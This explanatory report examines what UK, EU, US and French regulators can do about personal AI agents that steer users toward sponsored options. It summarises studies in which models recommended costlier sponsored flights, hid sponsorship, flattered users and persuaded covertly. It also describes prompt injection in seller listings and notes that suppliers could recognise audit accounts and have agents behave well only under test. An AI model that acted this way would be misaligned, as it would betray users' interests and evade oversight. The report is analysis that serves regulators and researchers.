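# What competition and consumer regulators can and cannot do to oversee AI agents

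## What are AI agents, and what do competition and consumer regulators do?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal with limited supervision by taking actions such as browsing, buying or sending messages. A personal AI agent acts for an individual consumer, through the accounts that the consumer connects to it. Meta and OpenAI began offering personal AI agents in September 2026, and people already use them to shop, book travel, send email and pay. Such an agent might act against its user's interests, for example by choosing a worse broadband contract because the provider pays the agent's supplier, or by pressing the user into a purchase. Competition and consumer regulators are the public bodies most readily available to deal with such cases. Their powers developed around shops, manufacturers and, more recently, online platforms.

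### From chatbots to agents

*Agentic AI and consumers* (March 2026), a research paper published by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), distinguishes agents from chatbots. A chatbot produces a response and leaves the user to decide what to do with it. An agent breaks a goal into smaller tasks, plans their order, fetches data from other services and carries out the steps, including payments. It may also keep a memory of past interactions to do better next time.

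Access to live information does not make a system an agent, since many chatbots can search the web. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), in which the CMA coordinates with the UK's financial, data protection and communications regulators, looks instead for a loop of planning and acting that runs until the task is complete. The DRCF's *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026) arranges AI services on a ladder of autonomy:

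- A tool does only what the user asks in the moment.
- An assistant plans a few steps and leaves the execution to the user.
- An operator handles a bounded job from start to finish once the user authorises it.
- A collaborator starts and coordinates work without constant prompting, but needs human approval for high-impact decisions.
- An autonomous actor makes decisions and manages resources with little human help.

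In March 2026 the DRCF classed most working products as assistants or operators and said collaborators were still mostly theoretical. Within six months, two large companies had consumer products that come close to its description of a collaborator.

### Muse and Dots

Meta launched Muse in the United States on 8 September 2026. People talk to it in its own app or in WhatsApp. Muse runs on a separate virtual machine in the cloud, with its own browser. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), it can fill in forms, book travel, send email and negotiate for its user, for example to lower a bill or get more for a used car. It keeps working after the user closes the app, and it makes unprompted suggestions based on what it remembers. Muse checks with the user before it sends an email or buys something. A second program, Sentinel, must approve anything Muse sends to the internet. For payments,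 a wallet from the processor Stripe generates a single-use card to hide the real card details.

Muse is free for most purposes, with paid plans for heavier use, though the technology site tbreak notes that new users must enter a payment card. Meta has since extended it to Canada and Mexico, and to the UK on 24 November. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told analysts on 21 October that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up a Muse agent. A quarter of them used it daily, most often for shopping, and the average purchase was over $200, according to Osmonbekov (2026), *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*. Counting everyone who set up an agent tends to overstate use. A few weeks after the launch, just over 3 million people gave Muse at least one prompt a week, according to internal figures in The Information's *Meta's Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly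 Users*.

OpenAI introduced Dots, a ChatGPT feature, in late September 2026 for subscribers paying $100 a month. On 2 December it opened them to the $20 plan and to users in the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland, according to *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026). Like Muse, a Dot can browse, send email and make purchases, within the limits of the accounts its user connects. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives household examples. In one, a Dot detects that the internet bill has gone up and looks for a better deal. In another, a Dot finds that a television its user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, reads the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves.

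Dots buy things through a payment service that requires a security check for every purchase and withholds the card details from the agent (OpenAI, *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet*, 2026). Only American subscribers can approve purchases this way so far (Keverenge, *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*, 2026). Only a rough upper limit is available for the number of people using Dots. ChatGPT has about 1.2 billion weekly users, of whom nearly 100 million were paying by the end of September (Inquisitr, *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users*, 2026).

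### Supplier, deployer, consumer

Three parties matter when something goes wrong with an agent, and the law treats them differently.

The supplier is the company that offers the agent, such as Meta for Muse or OpenAI for Dots. In a statement on Muse, the CMA (2026) pointed out that suppliers will always know far more than their customers about how an agent works and where it fails. The CMA therefore expects suppliers to explain the agent's risks and limits, make its controls easy to use, and write terms that won't surprise customers about who is responsible for a mistake.

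The deployer is a business that uses an agent to deal with its own customers. OpenAI also sells a product for this purpose, Presence, which it describes as a way for companies to deploy agents that answer questions, resolve problems and take approved actions (OpenAI, 2026). The DRCF imagines a large retailer whose agent recommends products, negotiates delivery slots, applies loyalty discounts and starts refunds. Under the CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), such a retailer is as responsible for the agent's actions as for an employee's, even if another company designed the agent. If the agent wrongly refuses a refund, the retailer cannot avoid responsibility by referring the customer to the software company.

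Finally, the consumer who delegates to an agent decides which accounts it may open and when it must ask her first, and she bears the consequences. The CMA encourages people to check these settings when they sign up and regularly afterwards.

A single purchase can involve all of them. Meta is working with partners including Shopify and Walmart on a standard that would let a consumer's agent deal with a shop's agent without going through a website. If Muse bought a lawnmower from a retailer's agent this way, Meta would be the supplier of Muse, the retailer would be the deployer of the other agent, and the consumer might never see the shop. If the lawnmower was the wrong one, she would first have to work out which agent had made the mistake. The DRCF expects this to get harder as more agents deal with each other.

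One company can also be both the deployer and the supplier of an agent. The CMA's guidance gives the example of a deal-comparison service that uses an agent to find the cheapest offers for its customers. The service may have bought the agent from another company, but it is the agent's supplier to its own customers.

### Loyalty and manipulation

An agent is loyal if it acts in the user's interest when that conflicts with the interests of its supplier or a third party. Suppose a consumer asks her agent to buy a particular kettle at the best price. One shop sells it for £30, and another sells it for £34 but pays the agent's supplier a fee on each sale. A loyal agent buys the £30 kettle. If the agent buys the £34 one because of the fee, it is steering, which means moving users towards options that pay its supplier more.

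The conflict in this example is plausible. Muse carries no advertising, according to The Next Web's *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent*, and Meta says it keeps users' conversations out of its advertising systems. But Zuckerberg told analysts that Meta plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them complete a sale. If only some sellers pay, Meta will earn more from some of Muse's choices than from others. Even a uniform fee would give Meta a reason to prefer that users buy something. These incentives don't prove that Muse acts on them, but they show why the CMA's list of risks from consumer agents begins with the risk that an agent may not be a "faithful servant".

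An agent that buys the £34 kettle because it misread a price has made an error, but it is not disloyal, because it was not serving anyone else instead of its user. The CMA also distinguishes error from disloyalty when it warns that even faithful agents can invent facts and act on them.

Manipulation means influencing a choice by exploiting weaknesses or hiding the influence, instead of giving reasons or information. For example, an agent might infer from a user's messages that he worries about money late at night, wait until 11 p.m. to bring up an insurance policy, and add that most fathers would not risk going without it. If it instead told him at breakfast what the policy covers and costs, it would be informing him. The CMA is concerned that an agent that has this much information about its user can tailor the pressure to him without him or anyone else noticing, especially if its supplier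 has tuned it to maximise sales or time spent.

The two failings often occur together, but either can occur without the other. An agent that frightens its user into cancelling a gym membership he never uses is manipulating him, though in his own interest. An agent that quietly buys the £34 kettle is disloyal, but it has not manipulated the user's choice of shop, because he never made one, and the law has difficulty with this kind of case.

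### Two bodies of law

Competition law protects rivalry between firms. It bans rivals from agreeing to fix prices or divide up customers. It also bans abuse of dominance, which occurs when a firm with great market power acts in a way that harms competition or exploits customers. Agencies can block mergers that would leave too little rivalry. Consumers are meant to benefit, mostly indirectly, through lower prices and better products.

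Consumer law protects the individual's decision. It bans unfair commercial practices, meaning conduct that misleads or pressures consumers or otherwise distorts their decisions, and it strikes out unfair contract terms. These rules apply to firms of any size, so a market trader who lies about a kettle breaks the same rule as a global platform that does so.

An AI agent can fall under consumer law, competition law, or both. If a small start-up advertises that its agent finds the best price, but the agent steers users to shops that pay the start-up, the problem falls under consumer law, because such a small firm cannot do much damage to competition. If a dominant platform's agent buys only from the platform's own shop, and the platform openly tells users so, nobody has been deceived, which weakens a consumer case. But rival shops have lost their route to customers, which is a matter for competition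 law.

Not every agency enforces both:

| Agency | Competition law | Consumer law |
|---|---|---|
| Competition and Markets Authority (UK) | Yes | Yes |
| European Commission | Yes, alongside national authorities | Mainly coordinates national authorities |
| Federal Trade Commission, or FTC (US) | Yes, alongside the Justice Department | Yes |
| Autorité de la concurrence (France) | Yes | No; a separate government directorate does |
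| AGCM (Italy) | Yes | Yes |
| CADE (Brazil) | Yes | No; a separate secretariat does |
| Australian Competition and Consumer Commission, or ACCC | Yes | Yes |

When an agent steers users, an agency with both competition and consumer powers can apply whichever law fits the facts better. The Autorité has only competition powers, so it must find a competition problem or leave the matter to another body.

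### Rules in advance and punishment afterwards

Under most of this law, Parliament or Congress passes a general ban, firms decide for themselves how to comply, and an agency steps in only once it suspects a breach. The agency then has to gather evidence and prove its case, which can take years. But a general ban also covers products nobody had thought of when legislators passed it, including AI agents.

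The UK and the EU have added rules, set in advance, for the largest platforms. The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) gives every designated "gatekeeper" a fixed list of things it must and must not do. In the UK, the CMA can designate a firm with entrenched power in a particular digital activity as having strategic market status (SMS), and then write rules for that firm alone. To enforce either kind of rule, the agency has to prove only that the firm broke it, not that the conduct harms competition. But someone must first foresee the harm and designate the right firms.

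Between them, the agencies have the following tools, though no agency has all of them:

- Guidance tells firms how the agency reads the law, before anybody has complained.
- In talks before launch, the agency presses a company to change a product or its terms while changes are still cheap.
- A market study examines how a whole market works and accuses no firm of breaking the law.
- An investigation tests whether a particular firm has broken competition or consumer law, and can end in an order to stop.
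- Interim measures are temporary orders that bind a firm while the investigation is still running.
- A conduct requirement is a binding rule that the CMA writes for one SMS firm in its designated activity.
- Fines punish a breach, and under UK consumer law they can reach 10% of a firm's worldwide turnover.
- Court orders and redress can force a firm to change its conduct or compensate the people it harmed.

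Legislators and agencies designed most of these tools for situations in which a firm presents an offer and a person looks at it and decides. Regulators can examine what the firm put on the label or the screen and assess whether it distorted the decision. By contrast, the DRCF describes a shopping agent that could collect personal data, compare products, accept a seller's terms, start the payment and pass data to a courier almost at once, without the user experiencing any of these as a separate decision. Muse and Dots still stop for the user's approval before they buy, but the user is approving an offer that the agent selected and may not know about the ones it discarded.

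The CMA's paper says that agents raise new questions about whether consumer protection tools are fit for purpose, but it also concludes that the UK's consumer and competition laws already provide a strong foundation. Both statements may be true, because a ban on misleading people can apply to an agent in principle and still be hard to use against one that deliberately chooses badly without misleading anyone. Agencies built up their powers to deal with shops and platforms that influence what people decide, so it is unclear how far those powers extend to products that make the decisions themselves.

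## How can an agent work against its user, and can outsiders detect it?

An agent might buy a £34 kettle instead of a £30 one for several reasons. The shop may pay the agent's supplier a commission, or the supplier may own the shop. Training may have given the agent a bias, such as a tendency to pick whatever is at the top of the page. Or the shop may have worded its product description to appeal to agents. The user gets a working kettle in every case, so can't tell which reason applies. A regulator needs to find out, because the supplier, the shop or nobody may be to blame.

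### Paid recommendations

Advertising in chatbots is recent. OpenAI began trials in ChatGPT in the United States in January 2026, according to the trade news site PPC Land. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) cites reports that the trials were earning about $100 million a year, on an annualized basis, within six weeks. Perplexity dropped its trials for fear of losing users' trust, and Anthropic said it would keep advertising out of Claude. A commission on each sale, like the one Meta plans for Muse, is a more natural arrangement for agents that buy things.

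A supplier can easily turn such a deal into steering. Adding one sentence about partner companies to the system prompt may be enough. The system prompt is a set of instructions that the supplier writes and the model reads before each conversation, and the user normally never sees it.

*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 23 language models, acting as flight-booking assistants, would favour a sponsor at the user's expense. The system prompt said that the company had sponsorship deals with three airlines and suggested, but did not order, that the assistant favour them. Each model then had to recommend one of two flights, and the sponsored one cost roughly twice as much. The researchers ran 100 trials for each combination of model, level of reasoning and type of user. They picked the sponsors at random in each trial so that a model's bias for or against particular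 airlines would not distort the result.

Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. On average, the models recommended it to 64% of users whose messages suggested a well-paid job and 49% of those who seemed poor. When a user asked to book with an airline that was not a sponsor, every model sometimes brought up a sponsored alternative. Claude 4.5 Opus recommended the sponsored flight less often than most models, but it failed to disclose the sponsorship in 98% of the cases where disclosure was relevant.

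The models behaved this way partly because they were instructed to, but the instruction was mild and they differed greatly in how far they followed it, so their training evidently matters too. The experiment shows how easily a supplier could make an agent work against its user, but not that any supplier has done so, because the researchers wrote the sponsorship deal themselves.

Maier and colleagues repeated the experiment on twelve models, ten of which anyone can download. Depending on the model, the sponsored flight was favored 17% to 81% of the time. In a harsher test, a user described money troubles to an assistant sponsored by payday lenders. The two OpenAI models promoted the lenders in all 200 trials, and the other ten models did so in 958 of 1,000.

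Maier and colleagues also found a simple defence. When the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, the share of sponsored recommendations across the ten downloadable models fell from 46.9% to 1.0%. The models evidently had the information they needed to serve the user, and used it when asked. But this defence depends on the user suspecting a problem and wanting to look at a table, and people delegate shopping to an agent largely to avoid making such comparisons themselves.

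### Favouring the supplier's own products

A supplier with its own products to promote may have a reason to bias its agent even if no outside seller pays it. The best-known measurement of this bias comes from *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a set of 660 prompts that test chatbots for dark patterns, meaning design tricks that push users towards choices they did not intend to make. One of its six categories, brand bias, covers answers that make the chatbot's maker or its products look better than competitors. Across 14 models from five companies, brand bias appeared in 29% of the relevant answers. The rate was 1% for Mistral 7B and 64% for GPT-4.

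The researchers wrote the prompts to provoke bad behaviour, so these rates don't show how often it occurs in ordinary use, and all of the models are now old. The data also cannot establish Kran and colleagues' conclusion that some companies explicitly designed their models to favour their own products, since a model might equally have learned to praise its maker from the maker's own publicity. The reason for the bias matters little to a rival that loses customers, but it would matter in a case that depended on proving intent.

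### Biases that nobody paid for

Agents also have preferences that no supplier seems to have asked for. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) tested agents in a mock online shop that displayed eight real Amazon listings in two rows of four. The agent was asked to choose one for a typical person. The experiment covered eight kinds of product, from toothpaste to washing machines, with 500 random variations of each. In every variation, the researchers shuffled the positions, altered prices, ratings and numbers of reviews, and added labels such as "Sponsored" or "Overall Pick". Because these changes were random, the researchers could attribute any consistent effect to them and not to the quality of the product.

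To separate the effects, they fitted a conditional logit model. In this model, each feature of a listing adds a fixed amount to a score U, or subtracts from it, and the probability that the agent picks product j out of the eight is:

exp(Uⱼ) / [exp(U₁) + exp(U₂) + … + exp(U₈)]

The "Sponsored" label cut the odds that GPT-4.1 would pick a product by about 22%, so a product it would otherwise choose 10% of the time falls to 8%. The "Overall Pick" label, which a shop gives to products it endorses, raised a product's chance of being picked from 10% to 20% with GPT-4.1 and from 10% to 43% with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

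A product's position on the page also had a large effect on which product the agents chose. A seller that moved from the bottom row to the top could roughly double its price and still be chosen as often by Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1, but could add only about 17% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Telling the agents to ignore position barely reduced the bias, which persisted when they received a plain text list instead of a web page. When otherwise identical products differed only slightly in price, GPT-4.1 also failed to choose the cheapest about 9% of the time.

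When an offer arrives can affect an agent's choice even more than the offer's position. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, in which agents for up to 100 customers deal with agents for 300 restaurants or building contractors. The customers' agents search, ask questions, receive offers and pay. Every model strongly tended to take the first acceptable offer. First offers won between 60% and 100% of the time and third offers almost never did, which gave the quickest seller a ten- to thirtyfold advantage. Raising the number of search results from three to 100 reduced the benefit to customers by 4% with GPT-4o and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4.

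*LLM Biases* (2026) lists position and popularity among the biases that come from the model itself. Such a bias is an error rather than disloyalty as long as nobody exploits it. But a shop that knows agents favour the top row can sell placement there. If the agent's supplier takes a share of that income, it is earning a commission, and the system prompt will contain no evidence of the arrangement.

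Agents marked down sponsored products in the mock shop but recommended them in the flight experiment, probably because the sponsorship came from different sources. In the shop, it was a label on another company's web page, and the agents treated it much as a wary shopper would. In the flight experiment, it came from the agent's own supplier. An agent may therefore protect its user fairly well against other companies' advertising but hardly at all against its supplier's.

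### Sellers who target the agent

Sellers are starting to write their listings for AI agents as well as people. Allouah and colleagues had a second AI system rewrite the description of one product per category, telling it not to invent any features. They ran the same 200 trials with the old and new text. The product's market share rose by an average of 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on which model was buying. Three-quarters of the rewrites made no measurable difference, but one raised a phone cover's share by 23.6 points. The rewrites made no false claims, and a human shopper might not have noticed the change.

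Bansal and colleagues also tested dishonest tactics in the Microsoft market. They compared honest descriptions of businesses with five manipulative ones: fake awards, invented customer reviews, scare stories about rivals' hygiene, and two strengths of prompt injection, which is text that imitates a system instruction so that the agent will obey it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these. GPT-4o and two smaller models did not, and prompt injection often diverted all of their payments to the dishonest seller. The researchers had designed the customers' agents to be loyal, with no sponsor to serve, so the customers' losses came from their agents' mistakes.

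Advertising is also moving into the software that agents use. Agents get data and functions from services called tool servers, and *Ads for Agents* (2026) deals with tool servers that deliver advertisements along with their results. An agent could pick up a sponsored suggestion that neither its supplier nor its user agreed to.

### Flattery, false urgency and personal pressure

In all these cases, the agent makes all or most of the choice. An agent can also influence a choice that the user makes.

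The gentlest way for an agent to work against its user is flattery. An agent that praises its user's taste and agrees with his opinions becomes pleasant to consult, and he may stop checking its advice. *DarkBench* measured two related behaviors, using prompts designed to provoke them. Sycophancy, in which the chatbot is slightly dishonest to reinforce what the user already believes, appeared in 13% of the answers to the prompts for that behavior. Attempts to build a sense of friendship with the user, often by misrepresenting what a chatbot is, appeared in 77% of the answers to theirs. Kran and colleagues could not examine the private system prompts of commercial chatbots, which may raise or lower these rates.

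False urgency, such as telling a user that only two rooms are left when there are plenty, is not among the six categories. Agents themselves seem hard to rush. In the mock shop, a label saying that only a few items remained had no clear effect on two of the models and made the third less likely to choose the product. This resistance protects users when an agent is buying for them, but it doesn't stop the agent from using the same trick on them.

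The best evidence on pressure comes from *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), an experiment in which 2,012 Americans who regularly read eBooks chose one from a catalogue of about 5,500. The researchers had marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, but most participants did not know this. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the others talked to a chatbot running one of five leading models.

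| What the participant used | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in identifying promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first, in neutral words | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

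In one experiment, chatting made little difference by itself. A chatbot that only put sponsored books first sold about as many of them as the search page did. Instructing the chatbot to persuade nearly tripled sales of sponsored books. Labels and an explicit warning reduced the effect by 5.7 points, too little to distinguish from chance. This result may be especially awkward for regulators, because disclosure is the usual remedy for hidden advertising.

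The chatbots personalised their pitches to what people had told them, but the techniques most closely linked to success were raising small doubts about the books that were not sponsored and describing those books in a flat sentence or two. They rarely made things up. Most of the persuasion therefore consisted of statements that were individually true or too vague to be false, so an investigator who searched the transcripts for lies would find few.

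It is less clear whether anyone was worse off. Participants could swap their book for a dollar, and those who had faced persuasion did so no more often than the rest. After learning about the sponsorship, about 5% changed their minds and took the money. Steering may do little damage when the products are randomly sponsored books costing under ten dollars, and Salvi and colleagues say that mortgages or electronics could be different. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) cautions, about the field in general, that which product a model selects does not measure how much the buyer benefits. It also points out that an agent can narrow the choice through the questions it asks before recommending anything, for example by asking about style but never about budget.

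### The French tests

France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, put 550 shopping questions to ChatGPT and Gemini between 20 and 30 May for its opinion on the market for AI agents, *Avis n° 26-A-05 du 17 juillet 2026* (2026). Of these, 350 were opening questions about buying electronics or household appliances, or booking transport or a hotel. The other 200 were follow-up questions asking for specific offers with prices. Officials recorded which websites each system visited and, for ChatGPT, which it cited.

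The two systems relied on different sources. ChatGPT consulted the discussion site Reddit for 306 of the 350 opening questions but cited it in only two answers. Gemini used YouTube most often for the opening questions and consulted the price-comparison site Idealo for 174 of the 200 follow-up questions. ChatGPT often translated French questions into English before searching, which brought in more English-language sources. A French shopper could therefore get advice based largely on American forum posts without the answer showing it.

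These tests did not look for steering. The officials did not vary commissions or assess whether the recommended products were good value. They also did not test purchases, because agents that can complete one were not yet available in France. The Autorité de la concurrence warns that its results have no statistical significance and cannot count as findings. It adds that it used both services' programming interfaces, which may behave differently from the apps that consumers see. Gemini's website, for example, appears to build in more of Google's own services. The agency published its questions, data and code and invited others to improve on them, so the tests are most useful as a starting point for developing a method.

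### How an audit works

A proper test for steering changes only one factor. The auditor creates test users with the same location, purchase history and request, and has the agent shop for each one. One seller pays a commission in the first group of tests but not in the second. If the agent picks that seller more often in the first group, by more than chance would explain, the commission is the cause.

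Outsiders can't switch a real commission on and off, which makes it hard to tell whether it changes what an agent recommends. They can compare sellers that pay with sellers that don't, but the ones that pay may also be cheaper or better known. The academic studies avoid this problem by building an assistant from a supplier's model and inventing the sponsorship. This isolates the effect of sponsorship on that model, but the product consumers use has a different system prompt and perhaps a different model.

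The auditor must also repeat each test many times, since an agent may give different answers to the same request. The number of runs depends on how small an effect the auditor wants to catch. Suppose that the sponsor wins a share p₁ of picks without the commission and p₂ with it. By the usual convention, the auditor accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm (the significance level) and wants an 80% chance of noticing a real effect (the power). The number of runs needed in each arm is then approximately:

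n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The figures 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% significance level and 80% power. For a rise from 20% to 25%, the bracket is 0.16 + 0.1875 = 0.3475 and the squared difference is 0.0025, so the auditor needs about 1,090 runs per arm. For a rise from 20% to 22%, the squared difference falls to 0.0004, and the auditor needs about 6,500 runs per arm.

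With 100 runs per test condition, a common size in these studies, an auditor could reliably detect a rise in how often the agent picks a given product only if it were as large as 20% to about 38%. Small academic tests therefore catch only crude steering. Subtler steering can still be worth a lot of money, since a shift of two percentage points over a million purchases moves 20,000 sales.

Auditors need many more test runs when agents personalise their behaviour. Wu and colleagues found that some models steered rich users far more than poor ones. An auditor who only looks at the average over all users can miss a strong effect on a few. Testing ten types of user on four types of product separately takes 40 comparisons. With two arms per comparison and 1,090 runs per arm, that is about 87,000 runs. At the 5% level, 40 comparisons would produce two false alarms on average even if the agent were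 honest. Guarding against those with the simplest correction roughly doubles the number of runs.

An audit's findings can become outdated when the supplier updates the model. Allouah and colleagues found that the preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash favored the bottom row of the page, while the official release favored the top row. Maier and colleagues measured a rate of 45% for GPT-4o where the original study implied about 71%, and they suspect that OpenAI changed the model between the two studies. Repeating the 87,000 runs every month would take more than a million runs a year. The consultancy EY, whose estimate PPC Land reports, puts the average cost of a multi-step agent task at $1.20 in 2026, so a year of audits would cost about $1.3 million. A large agency could afford that, but most consumer groups and university departments could not.

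Making test users convincing may be harder than funding the tests. Each test user on a real service needs an account, a payment card and a plausible history. A supplier could learn to recognise test accounts and have its agent behave well for them, much as Volkswagen programmed its cars to cut emissions during tests.

Most researchers use another AI model to score the answers, and small mistakes in that step can reverse a conclusion. In their first attempt, Maier and colleagues gave the judging model too little room to finish its work, and they measured a rate of sponsored recommendations of 4.7% when it should have been about 65%. In another case, the judging model read the assistant's private reasoning, found the word "sponsoring" there, and wrongly classified the sponsorship as disclosed to the user. The measured rate of concealment was 3%, compared with about 96% in the original study.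 A company defending itself in court would look for such mistakes, so an agency relying on an audit would have to keep every answer and disclose its code.

### What regulators can demand

A regulator can get around much of this because it can look inside the company. If the system prompt includes an instruction to prefer partners that pay, it proves that the supplier meant to steer users, without the need for 6,500 test runs. Contracts and payment data show which sellers pay and how much. Logs show what the agent did for real customers, including the offers it looked at and discarded, and a popular agent's logs hold far more cases than any outsider could simulate. The most powerful option is to order a test, since the supplier can run its actual product with the commission switched on and then off.

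Documents may not reveal a bias that an agent learned in training, though. If a supplier trained its agent by rewarding it for revenue, the agent could favour sellers that pay the supplier even if no prompt mentions them. To detect this bias, investigators would have to ask how the supplier trained and selected the model, or order a test. Logs also contain users' private messages, so collecting them creates a privacy problem for the agency.

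Some agencies have the staff for such work. The CMA has a unit of data scientists and engineers, and the FTC set up an Office of Technology in 2023. The European Commission can call on its Centre for Algorithmic Transparency in Seville. In France, the Autorité has a digital economy unit, and several public bodies share the services of PEReN, a government team of digital specialists. The officials took the method for their May tests from a similar study PEReN had run for the telecoms regulator, and the Autorité now wants PEReN to run further experiments on agents.

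The legal powers vary more. In an ordinary consumer or competition investigation, the CMA can require a company of any size to hand over documents and data. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 also lets it order a firm to perform a specified test, but only if the firm has strategic market status or is being investigated to decide whether it does. Under the DMA, the European Commission can demand access to a gatekeeper's data and algorithms, as well as information about its testing. The FTC can compel companies to produce documents, data and written answers, though no statute expressly lets it order an experiment. If a start-up's agent took secret commissions, a regulator could therefore read the start-up's contracts and prompts, but it might have to open test accounts and make purchases, as any outsider would, to see how the agent behaves.

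## What does consumer law already forbid?

A regulator that finds a secret commission in a supplier's contracts still has to show that the supplier broke the law. Consumer law in the UK, the EU and the US consists largely of general bans on treating consumers unfairly, with no rules specific to AI agents. How these bans apply to an agent depends heavily on what its supplier has told the user.

Suppose a user asks her agent to book a quiet, comfortable hotel in York for two nights. Two hotels fit, the Crown and the Bell, and both charge £200. The Bell is quieter and has better reviews, but it pays the agent's supplier a 3% commission (£6), while the Crown pays 8% (£16). The agent recommends the Crown without mentioning the Bell, the user approves, and the agent books it.

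### The British tests

The UK's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 bans unfair commercial practices. The ban applies to a trader that promotes another company's product as well as its own, so the agent's supplier can't escape it on the ground that the rooms belong to the Crown. In *AI shopping agents*, the law firm CMS says the definition of a commercial practice is wide enough to cover how suppliers design and operate their agents, but that the law here is untested.

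Under the main test, a regulator has to find one of four faults:

- A misleading action is false information, or a presentation that is likely to deceive people overall even if every statement in it is true.
- A misleading omission is a failure to provide information that the average consumer needs for an informed decision. Hiding the information or providing it too late also counts.
- An aggressive practice uses harassment, coercion or undue influence. Undue influence means exploiting a position of power to put pressure on a consumer, in a way that significantly limits her ability to make an informed decision.
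- A breach of professional diligence is a failure to show the skill and care that consumers can reasonably expect, judged by honest market practice or good faith.

The regulator must then show that the fault is likely to make the average consumer take a "transactional decision" that she would not have taken otherwise. A transactional decision is any decision about whether, how and on what terms to buy or keep a product, or about using a contractual right. The law assumes the average consumer is reasonably well informed, observant and cautious. If a practice is aimed at a particular group, or is likely to affect a group that is especially vulnerable to it, the average consumer means an average member of that group.

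In two situations, the regulator does not have to consider what the consumer would have decided. The Act lists practices that are always unfair, such as falsely claiming that an offer is about to end. When someone presents a product with its price in a way that enables people to buy it, the Act also requires them to include certain facts, such as the total price and the seller's identity. CMS gives the example of an agent that finds a £200 coffee machine and offers to buy it. If the agent leaves out a required fact, the agent's supplier may be in breach even if nobody is harmed.

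A separate law, the Consumer Rights Act 2015, deals with contract terms. A term is unfair if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance in the parties' rights and obligations, to the consumer's disadvantage. An unfair term does not bind the consumer.

### The European and American tests

The British rules on commercial practices come from the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, so the European tests are nearly the same. The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that the directive covers conduct before, during and after a sale, and that it applies to any trader that targets consumers in the EU, wherever the trader is based.

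In *Trento Sviluppo* (2013), the EU's Court of Justice held that a transactional decision includes steps closely related to a purchase, such as entering a shop. Signing up for an agent because of a misleading advertisement would presumably count too. In *Compass Banca* (2024), the court accepted that cognitive biases can impair even an average consumer's decisions, but a regulator still has to show that the particular practice is likely to distort such a consumer's behaviour.

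In the United States, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices", and the FTC can bring a case on either ground. A practice is deceptive if it involves a statement or omission that is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

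Unfairness has a stricter, three-part test, which Congress wrote into the Act in 1994. The practice must cause or be likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, consumers must be unable to reasonably avoid that injury, and benefits to consumers or competition must not outweigh it. Under the FTC's 1980 policy statement, a small loss to each of many people can add up to a substantial injury.

### What the CMA expects of businesses

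Under the CMA's March 2026 guidance, a business is as responsible for its AI agent's actions as it is for an employee's. A Canadian tribunal reached much the same conclusion in 2024, when it ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom the airline's website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

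The guidance also describes what a careful business does. Such a business tells customers that they are dealing with an AI system if this might affect their decisions. It tests the agent before using it and has someone with appropriate experience regularly review its exchanges. If the agent makes mistakes, the business quickly corrects the prompts or workflows, especially if many people or vulnerable customers are at risk. A business that buys its agent from another company has to check that the developer took proper steps. If the CMA accused a company of lacking professional diligence, it would probably compare the company's conduct with these practices.

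The guidance's closest example to the York booking is a deal-comparison service. The CMA expects such a service to disclose how much of the market it has searched, how it ranks the results and what links it has with suppliers. If the York agent considered only hotels that pay commission, the company that supplies the agent would need to disclose that too.

On 30 October 2026, the CMA and the other three members of the DRCF followed up with a joint statement, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy*, on how existing law applies to personal AI agents. A court could disagree with either document.

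### A secret commission

If the supplier never mentions the commission, the omission test fits best. Most people would want to know that their agent earns £10 more by sending them to the Crown, and many would ask to see other hotels if they knew. CMS gives almost the same example of a misleading practice, in which an agent does not reveal that a seller has paid it to promote a product.

The CMA has dealt with a similar problem on hotel booking websites. In 2019, six of them, including Expedia and Booking.com, agreed to tell people when the commission a hotel pays affects its place in the search results. No court ruled on whether the sites had broken the law, but the episode suggests how the CMA would approach the Crown's 8%.

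The EU's list of practices that are always unfair includes showing search results without clearly disclosing that someone paid for a higher ranking. A regulator could easily apply this rule to an agent that displays five hotels in order, but it is less clear whether an agent that proposes a single hotel is providing search results.

In the US, the FTC could call the secret commission a deceptive omission. It could also argue that the commission is unfair, since users can't avoid a conflict of interest they don't know about. The supplier would probably reply that one slightly noisy weekend is not a substantial injury and that commissions keep the agent cheap or free.

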